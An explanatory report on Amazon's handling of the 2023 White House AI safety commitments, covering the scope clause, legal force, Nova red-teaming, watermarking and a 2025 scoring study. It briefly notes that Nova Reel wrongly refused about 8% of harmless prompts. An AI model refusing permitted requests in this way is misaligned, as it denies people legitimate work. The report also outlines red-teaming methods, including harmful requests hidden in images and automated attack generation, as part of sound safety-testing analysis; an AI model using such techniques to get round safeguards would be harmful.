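# Amazon and the White House Voluntary AI Commitments of July 2023

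## What Amazon signed in July 2023

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises about the safety, security and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence (AI). Seven American companies accepted them on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. President Joe Biden's administration brokered the pledge while preparing an executive order and pressing Congress for legislation. The pledge mainly covers generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or computer code. Amazon built its own generative models, called Titan, and sold AI tools to other businesses through its cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

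*Pool Reports of July 21, 2023* (Smith, 2023) lists Adam Selipsky, then chief executive of AWS, among the seven executives who came to the White House for the announcement. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" and said the companies would implement them immediately. He added that managing the risks of AI would also require new laws and oversight.

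The White House issued two documents that day. One was a fact sheet, archived in AGORA, a collection of AI governance documents, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). It lists the seven companies and summarises each promise in a few sentences. The other, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains the full commitments, with specific duties under each heading. The fact sheet is broader, since in it the companies promise security testing of "their AI systems" before release, while the matching duty in the full text covers only certain future models.

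### The eight commitments

Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it fail or cause harm. A company's own staff can do this (internal red-teaming) or outsiders can (external), and the signatories promised both. For every major public release of a model within the pledge's scope, they agreed to draw on independent experts and to give significant attention to five areas:

- whether the model makes it easier to develop or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons;
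- whether it can help someone find or exploit flaws in software;
- what it can do when connected to other systems and tools, including physical equipment;
- whether it can make copies of itself, which the text calls self-replication;
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

The companies also promised to research how AI systems reach their decisions and how to make them harder to misuse. They did not promise to hold back a model that tested badly. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, noted that the commitments did not formally link red-team results to the decision to release a model. The post also found it unclear whether outside experts would see the final version of a model or an earlier one that might still change.

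Under the heading of information sharing, each company agreed only to establish or join a forum for developing and adopting shared safety standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about emerging risks and attempts to get round safeguards, wording that permits the exchange but does not require it. Five days after the signing, four of the companies founded such a body, the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon joined in May 2024.

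Two commitments deal with security. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Tim Fist, a researcher commenting in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), added that they can also retrain it to bring back behaviour its developer had suppressed. The companies therefore agreed to treat the unreleased weights of models in scope as core intellectual property. They would limit access to staff whose jobs required it, keep the weights in a secure environment, and run a "robust insider threat detection program" to watch for theft or leaks. That programme had to match the protection the company already gave its most valuable trade secrets.

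The other security commitment covers flaws found after release. The companies agreed to offer bounties, contests or prizes for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses in their AI systems, including unsafe behaviour. A company that already ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, could meet the commitment by adding its AI systems to that programme.

The longest commitment under the heading of trust is about recognising AI-generated sound and images. The companies could use watermarks, which are signals hidden in the content that a detector can find later, or provenance metadata, which is a signed record attached to a file stating how it was made, or both. The mark had to identify the service or model but did not have to identify the user. The companies also agreed to develop tools or APIs (interfaces through which other software can use a service) for checking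 whether content came from their own system. The commitment excludes text and the default voices of AI assistants, an exception relevant to Amazon as the maker of Alexa. It applies only to systems that a company introduces after developing its watermarking system, and it sets no deadline for that development.

The companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model in scope, covering its capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. The report had to include the safety evaluations, adversarial test results and a discussion of the model's effects on fairness and bias. Companies could withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

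The remaining two commitments are much looser. Under one, companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Under the other, they agree to support AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer, support training for students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology. Any large technology company could probably point to some activity under each.

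### Amazon's announcement of the same day

Amazon published its own account of the commitments on 21 July. It reproduced the eight headings almost word for word but left out most of the duties beneath them. The page includes the commitment to external red-teaming but does not mention independent experts or self-replication. It has a line on encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities, but nothing on bounties. It also omits the tool for detecting a company's own generated content and the required contents of the public reports. By contrast, OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, published the same day, reprinted the White House list with its clauses on scope and duration.

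The omissions did not shrink what Amazon had agreed to. Selipsky had attended on the company's behalf, and a week later Amazon wrote that it had "signed" the commitments at the White House. But they fit the way the company presented the pledge, which was as a continuation of existing work. Amazon wrote that the commitments "build on" its approach to responsible AI and were "aligned with" it. The examples it gave were all things it already had:

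- security scanning in CodeWhisperer, its coding assistant;
- filters for harmful content in Titan;
- SageMaker Clarify, a tool for measuring bias;
- AI Service Cards, the public documents on a service's intended uses, limits and design choices, which AWS had launched in 2022.

Amazon announced no new programme, date or budget, which makes the pledge's effect hard to assess. Its existing practice may already have met the commitments, in which case signing changed little. If its practice fell short, Amazon did not say where, so later improvements are hard to attribute to the pledge.

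### Which Amazon models the pledge covered

A sentence on scope in the official text determines how much of the pledge ever applied to Amazon. Where commitments mention particular models, they cover only "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave the example of models more powerful than any then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

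The model-specific commitments did not cover Titan as it stood in July 2023, or any other model then on the market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a law firm's note to clients, described the commitments as applying only to the next generation of models. A new Amazon model would have to be more powerful than all released models, including GPT-4, and not just more powerful than Titan.

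Whether the pledge covers a model released after July 2023 depends on what "current" means. If it refers to the day of signing, the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and more and more new models exceed it as the technology improves. Nova, the model family that Amazon announced in December 2024, would then be covered if it was more powerful overall than the best models of July 2023. If "current" refers to the day of each release, the threshold rises with the industry, and Nova would be covered only if it surpassed every rival model available in December 2024. Under this second reading, a company whose models were always slightly behind the leader's at release would never have to meet any of the model-specific commitments, however capable its models became.

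The fixed baseline is the more natural reading. The White House listed particular models and wrote "currently released", both of which tie the comparison to the date of the text. Amazon's paraphrase, "more powerful than any currently released foundation models", also supports this reading. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses. With a moving baseline, perhaps one of the seven companies would have had a model in scope at any given time, which would be odd given that all seven promised immediate action. In favor of the moving baseline, a frontier in ordinary speech is something that moves, and the White House offered the list of models only as an example. Under either reading, the text provides no way to measure which model is "overall more powerful" and names no one to decide. The list also offers no point of comparison for a model that generates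 sound.

The scope clause limits five of the eight commitments, which use the words "in scope" or "within scope": red-teaming, model weights, bounties, the marking of generated content, and public reports. The other three, on information sharing, research on societal risks and work on society's greatest challenges, have no such limit, so they applied to Amazon from the first day on either reading. Unfortunately, these three are also the vaguest, and nearly everything specific enough to check depends on a model being in scope.

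In September 2023 the administration used a different test for which models were covered. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applied the model-specific duties to any new model that outperformed the "most advanced model" the same company had built so far. Amazon's position would have been much simpler under that wording, because any model that outperformed its own previous best would be covered, regardless of what its rivals sold. Smaller and cheaper models in the same family might still not be covered.

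The September text probably did not apply to Amazon. It has no list of signatories and does not say that it replaces the July version. In the accompanying fact sheet, the White House described a "second round" of commitments from eight other companies (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) and presented it as building on the July pledge. A likely reason for the change is that the July formula would have required little of firms that did not compete at the frontier. The new text was stricter in this respect but weaker in others. For instance, it made red-teaming subject to contractual obligations.

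Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead wrote in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House had "modified the scope of the commitments". They cited both wordings and scored every signatory on its flagship model. This is a reasonable way to compare companies on one scale, but it does not establish that Amazon ever accepted the September terms.

### Missing terms, duration and legal force

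The pledge set no penalty for breaking it and no deadline for meeting it. Companies had to report on new models but not on their progress with the commitments, and no outside body was assigned to check. Wang and colleagues add that the text provides no "decidable criteria" for whether a company has done enough. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards*, another law firm's analysis, found the same gap in individual commitments, which included no common set of tests for red-teaming, no precise standard for watermarks, and no rule on how often or in how much detail to report. Fist, at CNAS, welcomed the pledge but wanted a way for companies to prove that they had met it. He wrote that, especially in security, doing something on paper is very different from doing it well enough to reduce the risk.

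Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, promised in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023) to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, and said that legislation was also needed. The official text describes the pledge as only a first step towards binding obligations.

The companies "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The commitments have no expiry date or withdrawal procedure and do not mention a change of government. The sentence on duration also leaves open whether federal, state or foreign regulations would count, and who would decide whether they covered the same issues. Because the companies stated only an intention, a company that changed its mind would not be breaking a contract.

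Some lawyers nevertheless thought the promises were enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and the states have very similar powers. The law firm Kelley Drye set out the argument in July 2023 in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*. Senior executives had publicly affirmed the commitments, and some companies had repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had already brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, including the Privacy Shield programme for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. Vague wording would not necessarily protect a company, because the FTC considers the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer. Kelley Drye thought the promises on testing and public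 reporting were specific enough to act on at once. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, agreed more cautiously that a company that broke its commitments could face action under Section 5.

The FTC has kept its authority over deceptive practices through a change of administration. Holland & Knight (2026) describe current policy as preserving that authority while limiting enforcement theories that may impede AI innovation. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reported that the agency also told companies selling access to AI models that they must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", though that warning was about customer data.

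The FTC would find it difficult to use this power against Amazon over the pledge. Liability for deception ordinarily requires a material statement, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, as the International Center for Law & Economics notes in comments on a separate FTC proposal about AI. Amazon told its customers less than the White House text contains, and it did tell them that the pledge was limited to future, more powerful models. The FTC would have to show that the pledge covered a particular Amazon model, and then that the company's conduct fell short of a commitment with no agreed test of fulfilment. It could more easily challenge a false statement by Amazon about what the company had done.

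## What Amazon said it had done, July 2023 to January 2025

Amazon gave its first full account of its AI safety practices in October 2023, three months after the signing. The UK government, which was about to host the AI Safety Summit, had asked several leading companies to outline their policies in nine areas. Amazon's answer, archived as *AI Safety Summit* (2023), covers some subjects missing from the company's later progress update, including the protection of model weights.

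### The October 2023 submission

Amazon wrote that it had assessed whether Titan made harm more likely or more severe than internet access alone would, and that it had found no added safety risk by that standard. It published no test results. It said that when its developers lacked the knowledge to assess a risk, it brought in outside experts, including "external red teaming vendors", but it did not name them. The British government had also asked under what conditions a company would consider it unsafe to continue deploying a model. Amazon replied that measuring the capabilities of frontier models was "an evolving science" and listed open research questions, but did not give any such conditions.

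The submission is most useful on security. Amazon said that its ordinary physical and digital safeguards covered the Titan models, "including their weights". It said that staff had only the access their jobs required, and that no engineer could add code until a second engineer had inspected it. It also reported using monitoring tools and a security team of former law-enforcement personnel to guard against insiders. These measures bear directly on the commitment about weights, but most were controls that AWS applied across its whole business. Amazon did not say whether Titan's weights had the same protection as its most valuable trade secrets, which was the standard in the pledge.

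Amazon was opening its existing channels for security reports to reports of AI flaws found after release. When asked in the British questionnaire how it gave people an incentive to report, Amazon described encouragement and prompt investigation but did not mention payment. On watermarks, it cited the White House commitments and said it was still "actively exploring" the options.

### The July 2024 progress update

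AWS published its next general account on 10 July 2024, the day of its New York summit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon updates its commitment to responsible use of generative AI* (2024). Vasi Philomin, the AWS vice-president for generative AI, wrote the account, *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI* (2024). He did not mention the White House, but he borrowed the pledge's wording for some headings, such as the one on collaboration "among companies and governments regarding trust and safety risks".

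Philomin reported that Titan Text had gone through "multiple iterations of red-teaming" on safety, security, privacy, veracity and fairness. He did not say how many testers there were, whether any came from outside the company, or what they found. He also did not mention testing whether the model would help with weapons or cyber-attacks, two areas the pledge singled out.

On public reporting, he counted more than 10 AI Service Cards, including one published in May 2024 for Titan Text Premier. That figure covers AWS's AI services in general, not only new generative models.

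The claims about collaboration are easier to check. In February 2024 Amazon joined the consortium that NIST had set up for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced AI. It was also contributing $5 million in credits for its own cloud to develop ways to evaluate foundation models. Philomin listed Amazon's membership of the Frontier Model Forum and its work with the child-safety organisation Thorn. Joining the Forum probably met the one firm duty under information sharing, but Philomin did not describe any information that Amazon had shared there.

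Much of the update concerned products for customers. Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock, for example, filters content for businesses that build applications on Bedrock, the AWS platform for using AI models. Philomin wrote that it blocks up to 85% of harmful content on top of a model's own protections. The figure is little evidence of how Amazon tested or protected Titan, though Guardrails may well make a customer's application safer. The examples under society's greatest challenges were also about customers. The building-technology company Brainbox AI and the drug maker Gilead were both using AWS for their own projects. Amazon's free AI courses were closer to the pledge, which included support for training students and workers.

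Philomin's update did not mention model weights, insider threats or bounties, so a reader of the update alone could not assess those commitments. The omission is weak evidence that Amazon lacked weight security and insider monitoring, because the company had described both nine months earlier.

At about the same time, Amazon published an undated policy article that did discuss the White House pledge by name. It called fears about AI "understandable yet still largely abstract" and praised the voluntary approach as a "public-private consensus". It cited largely the same evidence as Philomin: watermarks, more than 10 service cards, and the NIST consortium. The article mainly argues for continuing with voluntary commitments and adds very little about Amazon's own conduct.

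### How Amazon labels images and video

Amazon's practice changed most visibly in labelling after the signing. In late 2023, weeks after saying it was exploring watermarks, it previewed Titan Image Generator, which puts an invisible watermark in every picture. According to ETCentric's *Amazon Previews Titan Image Generator for Bedrock Clients*, Philomin told The Verge that the watermark was among the commitments Amazon had made at the White House. He also said it "cannot be cropped or compressed out". In the 2024 update he used the more cautious phrase "designed to be tamper-resistant".

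A detector followed in April 2024. AWS (2024) said that a user could upload an image to the Bedrock console, in two US regions, and receive a confidence score even if someone had modified the image. An API for the same check was in preview.

Amazon extended the watermark to two models in the Nova family, Canvas for images and Reel for video. Both add it while generating the content, and Reel puts it in every frame. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), the technical report, describes a watermark strengthened against rotation, resizing, flipping and colour inversion, and able to withstand a common form of video compression. Amazon gave no detection or error rates in the report, so outsiders cannot tell how often the watermark survives.

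Canvas also attaches provenance metadata in the format of the industry coalition C2PA. According to the service card *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), the metadata includes the model, the platform and the type of task. Reel had only the watermark at launch. Amazon began adding metadata to videos made with Reel 1.1 on 17 June 2025, according to AWS News Feed (2025). The pledge allowed either method, so the delay did not breach it.

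Viewers can't see either label by looking at a picture. To read the metadata, they have to load the file into a public tool such as Verify. The metadata is stored in the file, so a screenshot doesn't include it. The watermark is in the image itself and is more likely to survive, but finding it requires Amazon's detector. A positive result is good evidence that the content came from an Amazon model, but a negative result proves very little, because another company's model may have made the image or someone may have damaged the watermark. Neither label shows who made the picture or whether it is misleading.

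The pledge also called for tools or APIs for checking content, but the record of what Amazon provided is less clear. In the Nova report, Amazon promised a detection API "soon after launch". The AWS user guide for Titan describes both the console feature and the preview API. A practitioner writing on the blog Barking Iguana found no documented way to run the detector for either Titan or Nova images. The guide and the blog post may date from different times.

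### What Amazon disclosed about testing Nova

Amazon announced Nova on 3 December 2024, as Fortune's *Amazon unveils its Nova collection of AI models to compete with ChatGPT* (2024) reported. Amazon released a technical report with the launch, and a copy dated March 2025 contains its most detailed account of its red-teaming. Amazon wrote that it used outside testers "in accordance with our commitment to the US White House". It did not discuss the scope clause, but it acted as though the pledge applied to Nova.

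Amazon named four outside testers:

- ActiveFence, a content-safety company, wrote more than 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories. Some tried to draw out hate speech, extremism or political misinformation, and others tried to manipulate the model or extract sensitive information.
- Deloitte put 30 questions to the model to see whether its scientific knowledge could help someone develop or use biological weapons.
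- The Gomes Group, a chemistry laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, used one set of 39 hazardous chemicals and another of 362 common ones. It also examined whether someone could assemble a dangerous capability from separate steps, such as purchasing chemicals and mixing them remotely.
- Nemesys Insights had eight experts, in two teams, plan attacks or smuggling with radioactive material over six hours. One scenario involved cobalt-60 and the other highly enriched uranium.

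ActiveFence confirms on its website that it tested Nova before release. Amazon's own staff developed more than 300 attack techniques, some of which hid harmful requests inside innocent-looking images. Amazon also used an automated system in which a language model wrote new attacks based on earlier ones that had worked.

The report describes its methods fairly specifically but gives almost no results. Deloitte "probed more deeply" into questions that had first produced "potentially concerning information", but Amazon did not say how many answers raised concern or what the follow-up found. For one of the chemistry tests, it mentioned "consistent accuracy" without giving the figure. By contrast, it published detailed quality scores, including that human raters preferred Canvas to OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 54.5% of comparisons. The pledge's exception for dangerous findings could justify withholding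 the model's answers about pathogens, but it is harder to see why it would justify not saying whether the model gave meaningful help.

The tests also covered only part of what the pledge listed. Amazon said that its in-house work included "all aspects of Cybersecurity red teaming", but the security tests it described in detail were about attacks on the model, while the pledge called for testing whether a model could help people attack other software. Amazon did not mention self-replication, which the pledge also listed, in its account of the red-teaming. It had started a partnership with METR, which evaluates AI models, to improve its objectives for monitoring and steering them, but reported no METR tests of Nova.

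AWS also issued service cards for the Nova models in December 2024. The July 2025 editions of the Canvas card and the Reel card, *Amazon Nova Reel* (2025), contain safety results, all from Amazon's own tests. The Reel results are for version 1.1, not the model Amazon launched in December 2024.

| Test | Nova Canvas | Nova Reel 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts blocked | 98.8% | 96.4% |
| Toxic content blocked | 98.1% | 95.8% |
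| Biased content blocked | 97.3% | 95.2% |
| Harmless prompts accepted | 98.1% | 92.1% |

The harmful-prompt test for Canvas had about 3,000 prompts, so roughly 36 got through. Reel wrongly refused about 8% of harmless prompts. Nobody outside Amazon can repeat the tests of harmful content, because the company keeps the prompts private. Still, these results concern safeguards on Amazon's own models. Customers cannot configure or switch off the filters in Canvas and Reel, whereas Guardrails is a tool they choose to add.

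AWS wrote that it saw "no indications" that either model increased access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, but it gave no data. The conclusion is plausible for models that produce only pictures and video, but it does not cover Nova's text models.

### The reply to the Brennan Center

On 18 December 2024, Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked Amazon for a statement on its progress. He asked companies to reply by 16 January and address each numbered commitment. Amazon missed the deadline, citing staff absences, and replied on 28 January 2025 in an email from Ellen Schrantz, *Request for Amazon statement on AI voluntary commitments before January 16th* (2025). Her statement was general and unnumbered. Google had answered under the numbered headings, although some of its entries were also quite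 general.

For each commitment, the table compares what Amazon reported in its submission to the British government, its progress update and its reply to the Brennan Center.

| Commitment | October 2023 | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | In-house and unnamed outside testers | Repeated human testing of Titan Text | In-house and outside testing of Nova |
| Information sharing | Plans to join industry exchanges | Frontier Model Forum, NIST consortium | Frontier Model Forum, federal cybersecurity initiative |
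| Model weights and insider threats | Access controls, monitoring, investigators | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reporting of flaws | Existing channels opened to AI reports | Nothing | Encouragement for researchers |
| Marking of generated content | Under study | Watermark and detector for Titan images | Watermarks for Canvas and Reel, metadata for Canvas |
| Public reports | Titan service card in preparation | More than 10 service cards | Nothing |
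| Research on societal risks | Grants and papers on fairness and privacy | More than 500 papers, studies and blog posts on responsible AI | Membership of the Partnership on AI |
| Society's greatest challenges | Scholarships, free courses | Customers' projects, free courses | Nothing |

Schrantz understated what Amazon had already made public by leaving out the service cards and the Nova technical report, both of which were relevant to the commitment on public reporting. On security, she described encryption and private connections for customers' data, which do not protect Amazon's model weights from theft by an insider. The technical report mentioned access controls on weights, but only in passing.

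Schrantz added that Amazon had worked with other companies on ways to test models for deception, but she did not name the companies or give results. She also wrote that "we incentivize the research community to help test our systems", and that Amazon encouraged "reputable researchers" to report vulnerabilities, including in its AI technologies. She did not say what the incentive was or identify any bounty, contest or prize.

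## What outside reviewers found

Two publications reviewed the pledge around its first anniversary, and neither concluded much about Amazon. On 22 July 2024 MIT Technology Review ran *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (Heikkila, 2024). Heikkila asked the seven original signatories how they had addressed each commitment. Amazon and the others all replied, except Inflection. Wang and colleagues later summarised the article as finding evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, and less on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reports. Those findings describe the companies as a group and rest largely on their own brief answers.

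Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was harsher, but the failures it identified were at other companies. Amazon appears only in a quotation from Shannon Kellogg, its vice-president of public policy, who said the commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers and governments. In the same article, Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed AI companies for the site AI Lab Watch, thought most companies technically met most commitments, often weakly. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained that outsiders didn't know what the companies tested for or what they found.

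### How the 2025 study scored companies

Wang and colleagues released the most detailed assessment of Amazon in August 2025 and revised it that September. They scored all 16 companies that had signed by then: the original seven, the eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, two to seven per commitment, and took the wording of each indicator from the White House text. A company received one point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met, and zero for the rest.

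The researchers began with each company's blog posts, technical reports, model documentation and policies, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything they had missed. They accepted only what a company had itself disclosed by 31 December 2024, and left out journalism, leaks and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at each company's flagship, whether or not the scope clause covered it. Amazon's flagship was Nova, released only four weeks before the cut-off.

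Two of the four authors scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", which is a little generous. Companies earned a point on slightly more than half of the indicators, so two people scoring at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. All four authors discussed the disputed scores until they reached a decision. There were about seven of these per company, enough to matter because each point is worth 3.3 percentage points. The authors attribute much of the disagreement to the pledge's ambiguous wording. They published a reason for every score, with the source where they had one, so readers can check each decision on Amazon.

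### Amazon's scores

Amazon received 20 of the 30 points, or 66.7%, the same as Meta. This was above the 53.3% average for all signatories but below the 69.0% average for the seven companies that signed in July 2023. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%.

| Commitment | Amazon's points | Amazon's score | Average of 16 companies |
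|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 1 of 3 | 33% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 | 75% | 53% |
| Model weight security | 1 of 3 | 33% | 23% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 1 of 2 | 50% | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 of 4 | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | 86% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | 75% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 1 of 3 | 33% | 35% |

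The average score for weight security is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets no points on this commitment in the text but all three in the score tables. Amazon gets one point throughout, more than at least ten of the 16 companies, which get none.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74.4%, and the other companies averaged 40.7%. Part of that gap comes from how the companies were scored. Amazon received two of its information-sharing points for belonging to the Forum, one for sharing with other companies and one for being in a body that shares information on risks. It received a third for joining the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. None of the three points required evidence that Amazon itself had shared anything.

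### The ten indicators Amazon missed

| Missed indicator | Reason for the zero |
|---|---|
| External red-teaming | No relevant evidence |
| Red-teaming of all the listed risks | No evidence of tests for self-replication or for the effects of system interaction and tool use |
| Information sharing with government | No relevant evidence |
| Insider threat detection | No evidence specific to Nova |
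| Access to weights limited to relevant staff | No evidence of such a limit for staff training Amazon's models |
| Bounties, contests or prizes | No relevant evidence |
| Results of adversarial testing | Amazon reported its methods but not the results |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | Amazon described training its employees, but not the powers of such a team |
| AI research on society's greatest challenges | Amazon's examples were commercial services |
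| Helping citizens understand AI | No relevant evidence |

No company received the point for helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing information with government, because both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Amazon was a member of the Institute's consortium, but its membership did not count because Wang and colleagues required companies to share non-public information and found no evidence of such sharing through the consortium. Only Google and Inflection met the requirement for trust and safety teams, which was to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources or real authority.

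The zero for adversarial testing is the best supported of the ten, because the pledge required companies to report these results for models in scope and Amazon left nearly all of them out of its Nova report. The zero for covering all the listed risks is also justified, because neither the general account of red-teaming that the researchers cited nor Amazon's more detailed Nova report mentions self-replication, one of those risks.

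The two zeros on weight security are more debatable. Amazon had described both kinds of safeguard in its October 2023 submission to the British government, which Wang and colleagues do not cite in their reasons for Amazon's scores. Even if they had considered it, they might have rejected it because it was about Titan and they wanted evidence about Nova. But they were less strict when they awarded Amazon its one point on this commitment, for describing "its security practices for model weights on AWS". They do not mention Nova in their reason for that point, or say whether the weights belonged to Amazon or its cloud customers.

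### How well the score holds up

Amazon's zero for external red-teaming appears to be a mistake. Wang and colleagues wrote that they had found no relevant evidence, but in explaining Amazon's zero for adversarial testing, they wrote that the company reported using "human, automated, internal, and external red teaming mechanisms". Amazon had also named four outside testers for Nova. Wang and colleagues may have applied a stricter standard, since they refused Apple the same point because its outside testing did not amount to a detailed programme, but they did not give that reason for Amazon. With this point, Amazon would have 21 of 30, or 70%.

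One of Amazon's points does not reflect its conduct. The researchers credited it with robust watermarking or provenance for audio because Nova did not produce audio. They gave such points to every company without a relevant model, and they acknowledge that this inflated the watermarking scores. Without the point, Amazon has 19 of 30, or 63.3%. Dropping the indicator altogether is arguably fairer, since Amazon had no audio to label, and gives 19 of 29, or 65.5%. If the audio point is removed and the one for external red-teaming is added, the total remains 20.

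For the commitment on outside reports of flaws, the study has separate indicators for setting up new bounties and for adding AI systems to an existing programme, although the pledge required only one of these. A company could therefore meet the commitment and still score 50%. Amazon received the point for including AI in an existing programme because its Vulnerability Research programme accepted submissions about generative AI, so it may have kept the whole commitment. However, the stated reason does not show that the programme paid anyone, as a bounty would. The source is also dated 2025, after the study's cut-off, although the page may have existed earlier.

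Amazon's 86% score for public reporting makes its reports look better than they are. Wang and colleagues gave it the point for safety evaluations because it reported having tested Nova for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the point for societal risks because it described tests on hate speech, political misinformation and extremism. Neither point depended on the test results. The researchers were stricter with Apple on safety evaluations, giving it a zero even though they noted that it had reported response rates to hostile prompts and human ratings of harmful output.

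The reviewers gave Amazon credit for some of its commercial work but not all of it. They did not count services for drug developers and energy companies as research on society's greatest challenges, which seems right, since AWS would presumably have sold those services without any pledge. But they gave Amazon a point for advancing AI safety research because it had developed and shared tools for safeguards and safety evaluations. They cited the company's July 2024 progress update, where the main examples of such tools were products for AWS customers.

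That update is the source, alone or with another document, for nine of Amazon's 20 points, including those for internal red-teaming, all three for information sharing, and the one for child-protection work with Thorn. The researchers also read other Amazon documents, but the study's rules excluded any source that might have contradicted the company's own. They also chose to give credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Their example was Meta, which received the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

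The overall percentage also depends on how much weight each commitment gets. Public reporting has seven indicators and third-party reporting only two, so public reporting counts more than three times as much. Weighting the eight commitments equally lowers Amazon's score to 61%, just behind Meta's 63%. Amazon's score falls because it did well on the commitments with the most indicators and poorly on red-teaming and weight security, which have three each. No weighting is obviously correct, and the White House did not rank its commitments.

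Amazon's rank is fairly secure under all of these adjustments. If the other companies' scores stayed the same, it would be alone in fifth place at 70% and sixth at 63.3%, still ten points ahead of IBM. Its exact percentage is much less certain, and a gap of one or two points between Amazon and a neighbouring company probably means very little.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, but it does not prove that Amazon broke a promise. The companies agreed to publish what they did only under the heading of public reporting, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could satisfy the pledge without leaving any public trace. Companies sometimes have good reasons not to publish details. A detailed description of how Amazon protects its model weights or monitors for insider threats would help a thief, and a company may not be free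 to disclose what it has shared with a government. The researchers may also have missed evidence, since companies remove old pages and bury documents deep in their websites.

Wang and colleagues reply that missing disclosure is itself a fault, because the companies made these promises publicly, one stated aim was to earn public trust, and each company controls its own score by choosing what to publish. They also point out that, for each indicator on model weight security, at least one company had disclosed enough to earn the point. Anthropic, for instance, had said that it ran an insider risk programme. They argue that other companies could disclose as much without weakening their security, and they recommend that future pledges require a progress report after six months. They offer as a model Anthropic's web page, which lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Amazon's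 July 2024 update had no such list.

The reply is convincing as a criticism of Amazon's openness, because confirming that an insider programme covers Nova's weights, or saying whether a bounty exists, would give an attacker almost nothing. But the score still doesn't measure conduct. Amazon may have had an excellent insider programme and received a zero, while a company with a weak one could receive a point for mentioning it. The study also can't show whether the pledge changed anything, because it doesn't compare what each company did before and after signing.

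### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is a partial check on Amazon's high score for public reporting. CRFM has used the index since 2023 to score developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The December 2025 edition covers 13 companies, including Amazon. The index is not fully independent of the pledge study, because Rishi Bommasani worked on both and the study took its method from the index's first edition.

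The index covers much that the pledge left out, including the data used to build a model. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gives Amazon the point for the first indicator, which covers how a company acquires training data. Amazon had disclosed that, for Nova, it licensed data, crawled the web, generated synthetic data and had people create or annotate material. It also listed "proprietary data" but did not say whether this came from its own products and services, one of the sources the indicator covers.

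None of the seven indicators for public reporting in the pledge study concerns training data or the computing power used in training, so Amazon could keep its 86% without disclosing anything about either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds that these are among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but that is poor evidence that Amazon became less transparent. As Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes, the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators, and CRFM made several of them harder to satisfy.

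## The pledge and Amazon's conduct since 2025

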